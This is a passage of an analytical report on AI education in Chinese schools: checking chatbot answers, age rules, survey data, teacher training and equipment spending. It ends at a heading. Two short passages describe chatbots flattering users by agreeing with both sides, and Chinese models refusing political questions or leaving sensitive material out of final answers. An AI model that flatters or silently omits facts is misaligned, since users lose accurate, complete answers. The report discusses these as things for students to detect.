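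The cocoon forms through repetition. Suppose a reading app suggests ten books, six of them science fiction, to a girl who slightly prefers science fiction to history. She opens mostly the science fiction, so the next ten suggestions include eight science fiction books. Every suggestion is a book she might enjoy, but after a few more rounds the app stops suggesting history, which she never asked it to do.

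Chatbots can also narrow a student's view by agreeing with what the student already thinks. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. A class could test for this by having one group ask a chatbot why homework is useful and another ask why it is useless. If the chatbot confidently agrees with both groups, the students will have seen flattery, even if every sentence in both answers is true.

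Press accounts of the course describe warnings and discussions far more often than exercises in which students trace a claim to its source. One of the clearest Chinese methods for tracing claims comes from an online class for parents, run by a national platform that corrects rumours about education. 中国教育新闻网's *AI生成真假难辨，家长需要怎样的网络信息素养？* (2026) lists the method's three questions: who is saying this, what are they saying, and why? For claims about policy, the class teaches parents to look for the original document on the website of the ministry, the provincial education department or the school, and to treat the news as doubtful until they find an official source.

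### One false answer from start to finish

The parents' class includes a real rumour that works well as an example for students. A message in a parents' group claimed that Shenzhen was likely to introduce 12 years of compulsory education, and some parents began discussing whether they still needed to buy a flat near a good school. The city's education bureau said the claim was false.

A grade 8 student in Shenzhen who is preparing a short talk about schools in China might ask a chatbot how long compulsory education lasts. The chatbot's answer, invented for this example, reads: "Compulsory education in China lasts nine years, but Shenzhen extended it to 12 in September 2026. The city's education bureau announced the change in a notice, so students there no longer have to take the senior high entrance exam."

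This sounds plausible because it begins with a true statement, names a responsible office and ends with a conclusion that seems to follow. The student's first task is to split it into claims she can check one at a time.

| Claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory education in China lasts nine years | The Compulsory Education Law, on a government website | True |
| Shenzhen extended it to 12 years | The city education bureau's statement on the rumour | False; the length is set nationally |
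| The bureau announced this in a notice | The list of notices on the bureau's website | No such notice |
| Students no longer take the entrance exam | This year's admission rules, from the city or the school | Needs its own check |

If she has time to check only one claim, the second is the best choice. Ross suggests extra care with surprising conclusions, exact figures, quotations and dates, and this claim is surprising and gives a date. If she has learned that a national law sets the nine years, she might also wonder how a city could change that.

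The last claim could still be true even if the second is false, because the city could have changed its exam for some other reason. The student may want to cross it out as soon as the second turns out to be false, since it seems to depend on it, but can only find out whether it is true by checking the current rules.

A student could try two shortcuts, but both would probably fail. If she asked the chatbot whether it was sure, a changed answer would be a useful warning, but a repeated answer would prove very little. If she searched the web, she might find the claim on ten pages, but they would count as one source if all ten had copied the same message.

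The value test comes in when she decides what to do with the answer. If she had sent it to her parents' group before checking, a family might have changed its plans for buying a home. In the talk itself, she could write:

> A national law sets compulsory education in China at nine years. A chatbot's answer gave 12 years for Shenzhen, but the city's education bureau has said this is false. I couldn't find the notice the answer mentioned. I am leaving out its claim about the entrance exam until I have read this year's rules.

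This is longer than "nine years", and she wouldn't need it for every fact in the talk. But it shows her teacher what the AI contributed, what she corrected and what she still doesn't know. The whole check might take 15 minutes, so a class could do one or two in a lesson.

### When the textbook has the last word

The check of the Shenzhen claim ends with a law and an official statement, which are the right sources because governments make school policy. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) recommends a similar order more generally, advising students not to rush to AI for information before they have consulted good textbooks or authoritative sources.

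This is good advice for most school subjects, because a child who has read the textbook page on photosynthesis can compare the chatbot's answer with it. The order also suits primary students. The guide bars them from using open-ended AI generation on their own, so the teacher will usually be the one who shows them a false answer.

However, a student can follow the advice and still replace one authority with another. A columnist who writes as 骏瑜78 sees this as a general weakness of Chinese schooling. The columnist's June 2026 essay on the website Huxiu, *比误食毒蘑菇更可怕的，是迷信人生像高考一样有标准答案*, begins with examples of people who trusted AI too much. One ate a poisonous mushroom after using an AI app to identify it, and another lost 600 yuan by following a chatbot's advice on a plane ticket. The columnist argues that schools train people to expect a single standard answer, and that a chatbot gives them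 one in the voice of an expert.

The cases are anecdotes, and the columnist admits that some such stories may be exaggerated or leave out a warning that the user ignored. People who went to very different schools also believe chatbots, so Chinese schooling can't be the whole explanation. But the essay gives a good example of how to question AI without relying on an authority. If an AI travel plan for June in the northern hemisphere has the sun setting at five in the afternoon, a student can reject it by thinking about what June evenings are like.

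China's curriculum already has some room for this kind of reasoning. Ross (2026) writes in *How Does China Define AI Literacy for Students?* that the 2022 national information technology standards ask students to compare results with and without AI. He adds that the assessment section of the 2025 guidelines on general AI education suggests that students explain why they chose a tool and show how they revised its work.

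### State content rules

Checking an AI's answer against an authority is hardest to defend on political questions, because the government may be a party to the dispute. The government also sets rules for the chatbots. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by the internet regulator and six other bodies, including the Ministry of Education. The services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce, among other things, content that incites people to subvert state power or that undermines national unity. The measures also require companies to make their output more accurate and reliable.

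In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and abroad 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer much more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, sometimes included sensitive material in its written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Content rules probably cause much of this, though Chinese models may also learn from text that censors have already filtered.

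When an AI refuses to answer, the student at least knows that something is missing. An omission is harder to catch with the method in the Shenzhen example, because it starts from a list of the claims in the answer, and a missing fact won't be on that list. Comparing several sources is the usual remedy, but textbooks, news sites and search engines in China are also subject to political controls, so they may leave out the same fact.

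The Chinese Ministry of Education's main published advice (its 2025 guide and the official's answers to Jiao about the 2026 framework) does not cover how to explain a chatbot that refuses a question or leaves out a subject. The official did list distorted information among AI's problems, along with unequal access and environmental costs. The guide comes closest in a passage on materials for remote schools, which warns that biased training data could push aside the views of minority groups. That warning is about omission, but it is addressed to the people who manage schools and concerns training data rather than rules about what a chatbot may say.

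In Xianyang, He Yanzhe introduced students to China's approach to governing AI and the compulsory national standard for labelling AI-generated content. From Zhu's account, he doesn't seem to have discussed how rules might limit an AI's answers.

The official case for value standards starts from the fact that an accurate or realistic result can still do harm. He gave the students an example when he warned them not to use AI to alter pictures of people maliciously, even as a joke. A child needs some idea of dignity and privacy to see what is wrong with a cruel picture of a classmate, because a fact check would not reveal it. The ministry's explanation of the framework's values refers to fairness, inclusion and safety, and the 2025 guide describes moral education as the fundamental task of schools.

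But the value standards are not only about harm to other people. The 2025 guide wants the use of generative AI to be "correct in direction, healthy in content, and positive in orientation", and "correct in direction" is a political phrase in China. Ross found explicit socialist values, patriotism among them, in each of the Chinese frameworks he examined. (He translated them with a customised chatbot, though several Chinese colleagues have reviewed its translations and found them good.)

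The ministry's three tests can therefore give different results. An answer about a policy failure might be true and well supported but not "positive in orientation", and the official gave Jiao no rule for such a case. A student who marks the answer as accurate but unsuitable to share has still exercised some judgement. If she learns to mark it as false because it is unsuitable, the lesson has taught her to disregard the evidence. It is unclear how often this comes up in class, and a cautious teacher will probably avoid such examples.

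Some students who learn to ask who is speaking and why may well ask the same about a newspaper or a ministry without being taught to, as defenders of the course could argue. But people often fail to carry a skill from one subject to another unless they practise it in both.

Teachers could at least help students practice noticing omissions without touching politics. A class might ask a chatbot for a short history of their own school, check each sentence, and interview a retired teacher about what the answer left out.

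## What may students and teachers use AI for?

Under the Chinese Ministry of Education's 2025 guide to generative AI, primary students should not use open-ended chatbots alone, junior high students may examine what chatbots produce, and senior high students may use them for research projects. The guide also sets rules on homework, exams and personal data. Most students had already tried AI when the guide came out, and much of their use was at home, where teachers couldn't see it.

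### The rules by age

The ministry doesn't define the "open-type" content generation that primary students may not use alone. The term presumably covers any program that writes or draws whatever a child asks for, but probably not an app that scores the pronunciation of a set sentence. Teachers may use generative AI as an aid in primary lessons. *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* (Zou, 2025), which reported the rule, included a photograph of primary students in Nantong using AI tools to modify their essays. Students may still do that with a teacher, but not alone at home.

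Junior high students may explore the "logical analysis of generated content" to a moderate extent. For example, a class could ask a chatbot to argue for longer school holidays and look for a step in the argument that doesn't follow. Senior high students may do inquiries that draw on how the technology works, such as testing how a chatbot's answer changes with the wording of the question.

Neither rule makes clear whether a 14-year-old may ask a chatbot to explain a physics problem at home. She probably may, because the ministry also recommends AI "study partners" that identify a student's weak points and suggest exercises.

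Beijing's education commission published its own guide in autumn 2026, which 央视新闻's *分学段划定AI“红线” 北京发布2026版《指南》* (2026) summarised.

| Stage | Ministry, 2025 | Beijing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | No open-ended generation alone; teachers may use it in class | Using AI tools alone "not recommended"; some use when the teacher is teaching with AI |
| Junior high | Moderate exploration of the logic of AI content | Moderate exploration with a teacher or parent present |
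| Senior high | Inquiry that draws on how the technology works | The same, with a teacher's permission |

Beijing's wording for primary students is softer than the ministry's, but it covers all AI tools. The commission is firmer about children aged three to six, who must not use companion apps that imitate a person. In November the Beijing district of Fengtai added its own guide, which requires senior high students to disclose their use of AI, according to *AI进校园，丰台划红线* (京报网, 2026).

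### Homework, exams and personal data

The ministry's rule on homework is weaker than some reports suggest. *Prohibit AI ghostwriting for homework* (2025), a news digest, describes an explicit ban on copying AI output as homework or exam answers. The ministry forbids cheating with AI and tells students to avoid AI in exams and tests, but for homework it says only that they should "avoid simply copying" what AI generates. That wording doesn't cover a student who rephrases every sentence of a chatbot's essay, even though she hasn't really written the essay herself.

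Shandong's August 2026 outline is stricter. According to Liu's report on it, students may not let AI write their assignments or complete their projects. This rule deals much better with an AI essay that a student has reworded than a rule against copying does, because it depends on who did the work rather than on whether the words match.

Local education departments are to keep an up-to-date whitelist of the AI tools that schools may use. The ministry also tells students and parents not to enter personal information into AI tools, and strictly forbids teachers to enter personal information or exam questions. But some of the uses it recommends need information about the student. For example, an AI study partner can't find a child's weak points without a record of her mistakes. A school could replace her name with a code, but the ministry doesn't explain which records count as personal information.

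### What teachers may hand over to AI

Teachers may use AI to draft lesson plans and slides, set homework at several levels of difficulty, and help mark it. In February 2026, the education bureau of Xiamen, a city on the south-east coast, published a list of such uses, *教师人工智能应用场景参考框架* (厦门市教育局, 2026). In one example, a teacher uploads the topic, the textbook content and information about how the class is doing, and the program suggests a lesson plan or improves an existing one.

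A national rule bans teachers from using generative AI as a substitute for "core teaching responsibilities", according to People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025). Shandong forbids teachers to let AI replace lesson preparation or teaching.

Ma Zhanyu, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, made a similar distinction between assistance and substitution in Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026). A teacher who asks AI for three ways to open a lesson, chooses one and changes it to suit her class is using AI for assistance. If she prints a finished plan from AI just before class, it has replaced her preparation. Most cases will fall somewhere in between, and an inspector who sees only the plan can't tell how much of the preparation the teacher did.

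The ministry is less consistent about students' questions. It prohibits teachers from using AI to answer them directly, but recommends AI "digital teachers" that answer questions in regions short of staff and pass the complex ones to a person. The ministry may object only to teachers who forward questions to a chatbot, but it doesn't explain the difference in the guide. It is clearer about marking. Teachers may use AI to help, but they should avoid using its output directly to evaluate a student.

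### What students were already doing

The best-known figures on students' AI use come from a China Youth and Children Research Center survey led by Sun Hongyan (孙宏艳). Her team used multi-stage random sampling to choose 8,563 students, from primary school to senior high, in towns and villages in Beijing, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Henan, Sichuan, Shaanxi and Liaoning (Sun, 2026, *中小学生使用人工智能的影响因素与核心能力*).

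According to *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds* (Zou, 2026), the survey ran from June to August 2025. The ministry had published its guide only in May, so the results show roughly what students were doing before the rules could have much effect.

A little over 60 percent of students had used AI at least once, and nearly one in five used it regularly. Zou also reports that 71 percent used it for homework, which must mean 71 percent of those who had ever used AI, or about 43 percent of all students.

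Much of this use was within the rules, at least for older students, because the 71 percent includes looking up information and getting ideas. Liu Yanhui (刘艳辉, 2026), in the newspaper commentary *上好中小学AI素养这门课*, cites the figure as evidence of a large gap between rules and practice. A better measure of that gap is the 16.8 percent who said they had AI write their homework for them. This may be a share of all students or only of those who had used AI, so the figure for all students could be from about 10 to 17 percent. Some students probably also didn't admit to it.

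Another 19.7 percent thought that doing homework with AI was not cheating. They aren't necessarily wrong, since the question doesn't distinguish between checking a sum and copying an essay. It is more worrying that 20.5 percent wanted to rely on AI and not think for themselves. Students who described their study load as very heavy were 20.9 percentage points more likely to want this than those with a very light load, and 7.1 points more likely to have AI write their homework. Cutting pointless homework might therefore reduce the temptation, though the correlation may also arise because weaker students both find the load heavier and want more help.

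### Good homework, weak exams

Some teachers see the effects in exams. Tang and Liu describe holiday essays that are all clearly structured and well written, followed by closed-book exams in which many of the same children write poorly.

*中小学生该不该有“AI学习搭子”* (北京日报, 2026), a Beijing Daily investigation from September, found the worst misuse of AI in essays. A junior high teacher had asked students who were travelling in the summer to write about their trip. One student handed in an account of Qufu, the home town of Confucius, but didn't know whose home town it was and couldn't describe anything in the museum there. The teacher suspected that the student had never visited Qufu.

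Another child's essay ended with a chatbot's offer to make the text livelier and more childlike. A teacher at Beijing No. 20 High School told a similar story at a conference, according to Yang Jie's (杨洁, 2026) China Youth Daily article *AI正悄悄“接管”作业，家长“管不管”？*.

These stories are good evidence that some students hand in work they haven't read, but weaker evidence that AI has made students worse at writing. Students have always written better with time, books and a parent nearby than in an exam hall, and none of the reports compares exam results from before and after students began using AI.

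In 2025 researchers at the China National Academy of Educational Sciences collected 650,000 responses from students, parents and teachers in a larger survey. In this survey, not Sun's, about half of parents said they had seen a change for the worse. Yang Jie reports that 35.0 percent of parents thought their child had become less able to solve problems alone, 21.6 percent that the child took homework less seriously, and 20.4 percent that the child remembered less. The parents may be right, but schoolwork also gets harder every year, and they can easily blame a new app for difficulties that come from the harder work.

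Students who do their own work can lose out too. Ms Zhou, a mother in Beijing, asked her child why their book of corrected mistakes was so much thicker than other children's. The child said the others photographed the questions and copied the answers, so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

### Confiding in a chatbot

In Sun's survey, 46.4 percent of students said that when something was troubling them, they only wanted to ask AI. In answer to another question, 21.5 percent said they would rather chat with AI than with a real person. Some students seem to have an attachment to AI that rules about homework don't address.

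The 46.4 percent figure calls for some caution, because Zou reports that just over 35 percent of students chatted with AI or shared their feelings with it. If more students want to confide only in AI than chat with it, many were probably agreeing with a survey statement rather than describing what they do. A national report on minors' internet use, published in September 2026, covered a different question and found that 23.1 percent of the young internet users surveyed worried about becoming psychologically dependent on AI (Li and Su [李 and 宿], 2026, *青少年发展蓝皮书揭示未成年人用网新特征*).

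Yang Jie adds that primary students were more likely than older ones to chat with AI or tell it their private thoughts. Primary students are also the group the ministry least wants using chatbots alone. The ministry does allow some emotional use, suggesting that students could tell an AI assistant about study anxiety under the guidance and supervision of teachers and parents. But a child who confides in a chatbot because she doesn't want adults to know is unlikely to do so with a teacher watching.

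Loneliness may lead students to chatbots, rather than result from using them. Students with a very bad relationship with their parents were 25.1 percentage points more likely than those with a very good one to prefer chatting with AI over people. Taking the chatbot away would not improve that relationship, although spending long hours with it could make the relationship worse.

### Strict limits or graded permission?

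The case for strict limits is strongest for young children. Yu Shengquan, a professor at Beijing Normal University, told Xinhua that children could suffer a "cognitive short-circuit" if AI took over tasks meant to develop their thinking. A seven-year-old who lets a chatbot write her sentences misses the practice she needs to learn to write, while an adult already knows how to write and can judge the chatbot's work.

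A Beijing university teacher with one child in primary school and another in secondary school told a round table that primary children have less self-control and quickly come to depend on AI for homework once they are allowed to use it freely. She said that secondary students' use is better hidden and harder to manage.

Cai Ke's argument, that an outright ban pushes students to hide their use, starts from the second problem. Beijing Daily's cases support him to some extent. Sisi, a grade 9 student, changed the wording of an AI essay so that nobody would notice, and her father found out only from the app's history. Ms Tian's strict ban on AI essays didn't work, so she agreed with her son that he would write first and let AI revise afterwards. (His was the essay with the chatbot's offer at the end, so the agreement didn't work very well either.)

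Sun's survey seems to offer stronger support. She divided families by how parents responded to their child's use of AI:

| Parents' approach | Child wants to rely on AI and not think | Child uses AI to learn about history, art and similar subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Support it and discuss how to use it | 19.5% | 48.8% |
| Accept it but stress the risks | 19.9% | 42.5% |
| Neither support nor oppose it | 22.4% | 34.8% |
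| Firmly oppose it | 36.6% | 26.8% |

Sun concludes that children's AI use is riskier and better hidden in families that ban AI or ignore it. But the table doesn't show that bans cause dependence. Some parents presumably banned AI because their child already relied on it too much. Bans were also more common where parents and children got on very badly, and those children were much more likely to want AI to think for them anyway. If the percentages cover only students who had used AI, the last row leaves out every child who obeyed the ban.

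In the survey, students were most likely to have AI write their homework if their families neither supported nor opposed AI, rather than if their families banned it. This is stronger evidence against leaving children to use AI as they like than against firm rules.

Under graded permission, each task would have its own rule for using AI, instead of one rule allowing or banning it for everything. Beijing's education commission sorts uses of AI into barred, limited and encouraged in its guide, and tells teachers to announce in advance what students may and may not use AI for in an assignment. For an essay about a grandparent, a grade 8 teacher might let students use AI to point out unclear sentences but not to write any of the essay. Students would mark the sentences they changed and keep the first draft. Sun similarly suggests that students mark the steps where AI helped in any homework, and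 that they spend some periods studying without AI.

The weakness of this approach is the extra work for everyone. Teachers have to write a rule for each task and read the record, and a student who is willing to cheat can have a chatbot invent a first draft too. The approach is much better suited to a 15-year-old who can explain her choices than to a child in grade 2, for whom "not without an adult" is easier to understand. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to, and the ministry's rules already loosen with age. The hardest cases are in grades 5 to 8, where many children can use a chatbot without help but can't yet judge when it is doing too much.

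Many parents want both more freedom and more control. Xu Haidong, who studied the parents' answers to the academy's survey, found that they feared their children would fall behind without AI but become dependent on it if they used it. A father in Wuhan who is weak at mathematics and English secretly asks AI for the answers, then explains them to his child. He has thought of letting the child ask Doubao directly but doesn't quite dare.

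Some families have made their own rules. One city father expects his child to do basic questions alone and to think about a hard one for 15 minutes before asking AI for a method, then go through it again. Xu says this kind of limited use helps children's thinking most, but Yang Jie's article gives no measurements to support that. Other parents told the researchers they would follow clear instructions if the school gave them any. Xu proposes a handbook that sorts homework situations into allowed, conditional and forbidden.

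### Where the rules can work

Schools can enforce the rules most easily in exams, where an invigilator can keep phones out of the room. They can also control their own devices and networks, so a whitelist should work reasonably well during lessons. A head teacher who visits a class will notice if a program is doing the teaching.

AI use is much harder to police in homework. Software that claims to detect AI writing misses some of it and flags some honest work, and the ministry warns teachers against relying too heavily on AI plagiarism tools. Suppose that 7 students in a class of 40 let AI write an essay, which is close to the share in Sun's survey. A tool that catches 80 percent of AI essays and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones would flag about six of the seven, plus about three of the 33 students who wrote their own, so about a third of the flagged students would be innocent. These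 error rates are made up, but teachers who use such tools rarely know the real ones.

Asking students to explain their answers is more reliable. Li Yun, a mother in Beijing, grew suspicious when her daughter, who had been leaving the hardest mathematics questions blank, suddenly began answering them completely and correctly. She asked for an explanation, and her daughter couldn't give one. A teacher could do the same, but spending two minutes with each of 45 students would take 90 minutes, or about two class periods. Questioning five students chosen at random takes ten minutes, and the others know they may be asked next time.

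Schools cannot supervise how children use AI in the evenings, and many families cannot either. In Huangshi, a city in Hubei province, a parent who guarded their child's phone through the October holiday learned that classmates were looking up answers on their grandparents' phones and earning the teacher's praise. The teacher later banned AI for homework. At Miaoxi Primary School in rural Hunan, head teacher Ning Dan told Zou that many students use their grandparents' phones because their parents work in distant cities. His school holds class meetings on using AI and talks to parents more often. The national report on minors' internet use recommends improving identity checks and the "minors' mode" in apps, but apps may well identify a child on a grandparent's phone as an adult.

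## Who teaches the lessons, with what equipment, and do rural schools get the same?

Information technology teachers usually teach AI in Chinese schools, because many schools fit the course into that subject. Liu Dantong in Nantong and Wang Yuan in Nanjing are both information technology teachers. So are the teachers from 42 Nanjing schools who stayed for practical training after the city handed over its first robot dogs on 5 September, as Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) reported in *四足机器人进校园啦！南京首批42所中小学试点* (2026). Where a school has nobody suitable, science, mathematics or even Chinese teachers teach the course.

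Few schools have enough AI lessons to fill a specialist's timetable. A primary school with 24 classes and eight AI lessons a year per class has 192 lessons to give, or five to six a week. A teacher who normally gives 15 lessons a week would spend about a third of her time on them. A village school with six classes has only 48 lessons a year, fewer than two a week, so it has little reason to hire anyone for them.

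### Too few teachers

The clearest figure on the teacher shortage comes from Tianjin, a port city near Beijing with the rank of a province. Since autumn 2025, its schools have had to teach AI for 30 class hours a year in grades 4 and 8. The city's education research institute sent questionnaires to primary and junior high schools and held interviews. Gao (高淑印, 2025), an official at the institute, reports in *打造跨学科人工智能教育教师队伍* that the most common complaint was a lack of teachers, which 74.9 percent mentioned. Many teachers also knew little about AI and had no systematic training.

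Gao doesn't give the number of replies or the wording of the questions, so the percentage is only a rough guide. It also dates from 2025, and Tianjin has trained more teachers since. But Tianjin is a large city with many universities, and a typical rural county would probably find it harder to recruit AI teachers. Comparable figures on teachers' confidence about the course are hard to find.

Tianjin responded by recruiting teachers of other subjects. Each school has to put one person in charge of the course and form a team of teachers from subjects such as information technology, mathematics and science. The city supplies unit plans, slides, short videos, assessment tools and a standard five-step lesson: introduce a situation, explore it, explain the principle, apply it and reflect. Districts can count the lessons towards a teacher's workload or consider them when giving awards. Gao says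 teachers without a background in AI can easily teach the lessons if they use these materials.

That seems optimistic. A Chinese-language teacher may be better than a programmer at getting students to question a text, but slides won't help her much when a student asks why adding more photographs made the classifier worse. The institute's own survey suggests that many teachers don't know enough to answer such questions.

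A teacher's background can also affect the content. Zeng, Huang and Yuan describe three views of the course among teachers. Some think it is programming or robotics, some think it means explaining technical concepts, and others think it is a way to develop thinking, ethical awareness and problem-solving. They warn that people who have taught information technology for years may treat the course as a continuation of that subject and forget that it is for every child. They suggest that before term, teachers write down what they think the course is, compare it with the 2025 guidelines and look for three differences.

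### Jiangsu's summer training

In the summer of 2026 Jiangsu livestreamed 16 class hours (11 to 12 hours) of teacher training. Experienced teachers and the province's subject advisers covered policy, general knowledge about AI and teaching methods. Teachers can still watch the recordings. Sun Qihua, the director of the provincial data centre, told Cheng and Wang that the training had reached nearly all the full-time and part-time teachers of the course and had received 9.03 million views in total.

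The 9.03 million views can't all be different people, because China has only 15.77 million teachers, including those in kindergartens. The views average about 564,000 for each of the 16 class hours, which is still far more than the number of teachers Jiangsu needs for the course. Many viewers presumably taught other subjects or watched the same session more than once, and some may have left the stream running while doing something else.

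In eleven or twelve hours, a teacher can learn what the course is for and see some examples, but that is little preparation for someone who has never trained a classifier and has to help 45 children do it. Neither Cheng and Wang nor the Jiangsu education department mentions a final test or a practice lesson, so the number of views is weak evidence that teachers were ready in September.

Zeng, Huang and Yuan similarly complain that most AI training for teachers is short, scattered and about policy or software, and that teachers get no support once they return to their classrooms. They propose starting with what each teacher finds difficult. Teachers who are unsure of the concepts would get more theory, and those who can't organise the class would watch a colleague do it. Teachers would leave with a finished lesson plan, try it out and meet again to discuss how it went. Longhua district in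 Shenzhen has trained more than 260 "seed teachers", and its course materials cover more than 120 schools. That is about two teachers per school, so there are enough for beginners to have someone to ask.

The national government wants AI to be part of every teacher's preparation. People's Daily reported in August that the government's 2026 summer teacher training included sessions on the history of AI and on how to teach the general course, and that AI is to become part of the teacher qualification exam. Adding AI to the exam could eventually help a great deal, since teachers of all subjects have to pass it, but it will do little for those who qualified years ago and were assigned the AI course this autumn.

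### A degree for AI teachers

Beijing Normal University, one of China's leading universities for teacher training, has started the country's first bachelor's degree in AI education. Xinhua presented the degree as an answer to a critical shortage of specialised teachers (*China's first bachelor's program in AI education to address teacher shortage*, 2025).

Lin Huanxin sat in on the first class in September and reported on it in *“人工智能教育”学什么？怎么学？* (林焕新, 2026). Lu Yu, who led the application for the degree, gave the students one large assignment for the term, which is to each design a complete AI lesson for primary, junior high or senior high school, with a plan, slides and something for the class to try. A student asked whether they were meant to teach children about AI or use AI to help them teach, and Lu said both.

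The degree combines lesson design with mathematics, machine learning and deep learning. Ethics and data security are also compulsory, according to *AI Education Bachelor's Programme at Beijing Normal University* (2026) in the OECD's policy database. Graduates should therefore know much more about AI than a teacher who has watched 16 class hours of video.

The first class of the new AI education degree will be very small. Beijing Normal University planned to admit about 15 students in 2026, Capital Normal University 20, Qingdao University 30 and South China Normal University 40, according to CCTV News (央视新闻) in *首批“人工智能教育”新专业启动招生 学什么、怎么学？* (2026). That makes about 105. Northeast Normal University and Beijing Institute of Technology also offer the degree, but Capital Education (首都教育) gives no intake for either in *北师大、北理工、首师大开设这一专业，今年首届招生* (2026).

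A rough estimate shows how far 105 students would go. China has about 187 million students in grades 1 to 12. With 40 students in a class and eight AI lessons a year:

187,000,000 ÷ 40 × 8 ≈ 37 million lessons a year

Over 35 weeks, this is a little more than a million lessons a week. If each specialist taught 15 lessons a week, China would need about 70,000 specialists. At 105 graduates a year, training that many would take more than 600 years.

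Students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will finish in 2030, when the ministry wants AI education to be nearly universal. Some will continue to a master's degree, and Capital Normal University also expects its graduates to work in museums and education companies. Intakes will surely grow, and the country doesn't need a specialist for every lesson. The degree will probably help schools more by producing people who can train other teachers and write good lessons than by supplying classroom teachers.

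Du Dewen teaches information technology at a boarding primary school in Gangcha, a county on the high grasslands of Qinghai province, and had come to Beijing on a training scheme for Tibetan areas. He told Lin Huanxin that herders' children know little about AI but are very interested in it. His assignment at Beijing Normal was to design a general AI course, and he could use the material straight away because he was already working on one for his school.

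### Kits and robot dogs in Nanjing

In 2025 Nanjing gave an AI experiment kit to each of its 625 schools that provide compulsory education, including rural, private and special schools. Pan Dongbiao, a senior official at the city's education bureau, told Zou and Su that the aim was to give all schools basic equipment, not to build a luxury AI laboratory for any one of them. At a presentation in June 2026, the city said that urban and rural schools had kits of the same standard and that the kits gave every student hands-on practice, according to Ziniu News in *"A超"启动！南京市发布中小学具身智能机器人足球联赛* (2026).

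Giving every school the same kit is a sensible start and is easy to check. But whether every student gets to use it depends on how many sets each school has, and neither report gives that number. If each school had one set, a city school with 2,000 students would have 20 times as many children sharing it as a village school with 100.

The robot dogs are for a much smaller group of 42 pilot schools chosen by Nanjing. Ten of them received theirs at the ceremony on 5 September. The dog is a BabyAlpha from the Nanjing company Weilan (蔚蓝科技). Liu Liyuan (刘丽媛, 2026) reported in *这只聪明“小狗”，将走进南京中小学校园* that each comes with a charging dock, a remote control and a teaching kit.

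Younger children get the A2, which they mainly play and interact with. The A3, for older students, has more computing power and responds to images and sound. These students are supposed to program it, add sensors and eventually control its movements directly. The city is training the teachers in three stages, starting with a group session and continuing with help in their own schools.

A robot dog can show students how an AI's mistake leads to a wrong movement, such as walking into a glass door after mistaking it for open space. A picture classifier that mistakes a cloth for a kite only shows the wrong word on a screen. With the robot, students can trace the mistake from the sensor to the decision to the movement, and discuss when the machine should stop and ask a person. But only a small group can use one dog at a time.

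Pan also wants to put the dogs in school entrance halls, technology rooms and after-school classes, so some of the benefit will come from students' curiosity outside the course. The pilot schools include the city's school for the blind and a special school in Qinhuai district. A robot that responds to speech and doesn't need a screen could be particularly useful for blind students.

A robot that carries a camera and microphone around a school also raises privacy questions. According to Liu Liyuan, the robot processes data on the device and encrypts what it stores, and schools are supposed to switch on the camera and microphone only when they need them. The robot also has an emergency stop.

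Nanjing's equipment centre is leading the writing of a guide to using these robots in schools, to accompany its voluntary standard for AI laboratories. The draft has four levels of use: playing with the robot, learning about it in the general course, doing experiments and programming, and carrying out projects. The guide was still being prepared when the first robot dogs arrived, so the pilot schools are helping to write it.

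### Textbooks and online lessons

AI changes every few months, but experts spend years on a curriculum standard, and textbooks must then be written and approved. By that time the technology has changed, as Liu, Hao and Zhou (刘三女牙, 郝晓晗 and 周子荷, 2026) point out in *中小学人工智能教育发展中的“破”与“立”*. Schools therefore choose what to teach based on their own limited understanding and the materials they can get.

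The way a classifier learns from labelled photographs has changed little in ten years, so a good textbook chapter on it would stay useful, but instructions for a particular chatbot might be out of date within a school year. It would make sense to print the principles and put the rest online.

Jiangsu relies heavily on online materials. Its free collection includes more than 130 courses from the national education platform, where the ministry publishes lessons that any school can use. The rest covers all 12 grades and comes from partners including Jiangnan University and iFlytek, a large Chinese company best known for speech recognition.

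*如何提升乡村学生人工智能素养* (Xu and Zhang [徐亚强 and 张琪], 2026) describes three ways to use the national platform. A school with little equipment can play a whole lesson while its own teacher pauses the video, asks questions and helps individual children. A more confident teacher can build her own lesson around a short video or worksheet. Students can also watch a video before class, do an activity together and use the platform's exercises afterwards.

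Internet access is no longer the main obstacle. All of China's primary and secondary schools have had an internet connection since 2020, Xinhua reported in *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026). A school can play a lesson with one connected computer and a projector, but a class of 40 needs more equipment to train a model.

### What the authorities have bought

Laurie Chen and Xiuyuan Ning of Reuters reviewed more than 100 government procurement documents for a November 2026 investigation. They found that authorities had committed at least US$31 million over the previous year to AI classroom equipment, training and teaching platforms. That averages roughly $300,000 per document.

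The $31 million comes to only about 17 cents for each student in grades 1 to 12. The real total is probably far higher because, as Stan (2026) explains in *China's AI education push*, the spending is spread across thousands of local budgets. Nobody adds it up officially. Reuters also quotes an estimate by the consultancy iResearch that China spent almost $83 billion on digital education in 2025. That category is much wider than AI lessons, so the two figures don't give a useful range for what the course costs.

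In November 2026 the technology outlet Yuntoutiao (云头条) published a tender notice from Shangdang, a district in the northern province of Shanxi, in *7879 万、AI + 智慧教育大单* (2026). The district wanted to spend 78.79 million yuan (about $11 million) on 32 "key schools", an average of nearly 2.5 million yuan each. This single tender is worth more than a third of the total that Reuters found.

Most of the Shangdang money has little to do with lessons about AI. The list includes security systems, libraries, sports technology, psychological support and equipment for recording lessons. Only the "AI training base" is clearly for learning about AI, though students might also learn something from the simulated experiments. Millions reported in a headline as spending on "AI education" can therefore go mainly to cameras and software for running a school. Shangdang chose its key schools for the upgrade,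 whereas Nanjing sent its kits to every school.

### Do suppliers gain more than students?

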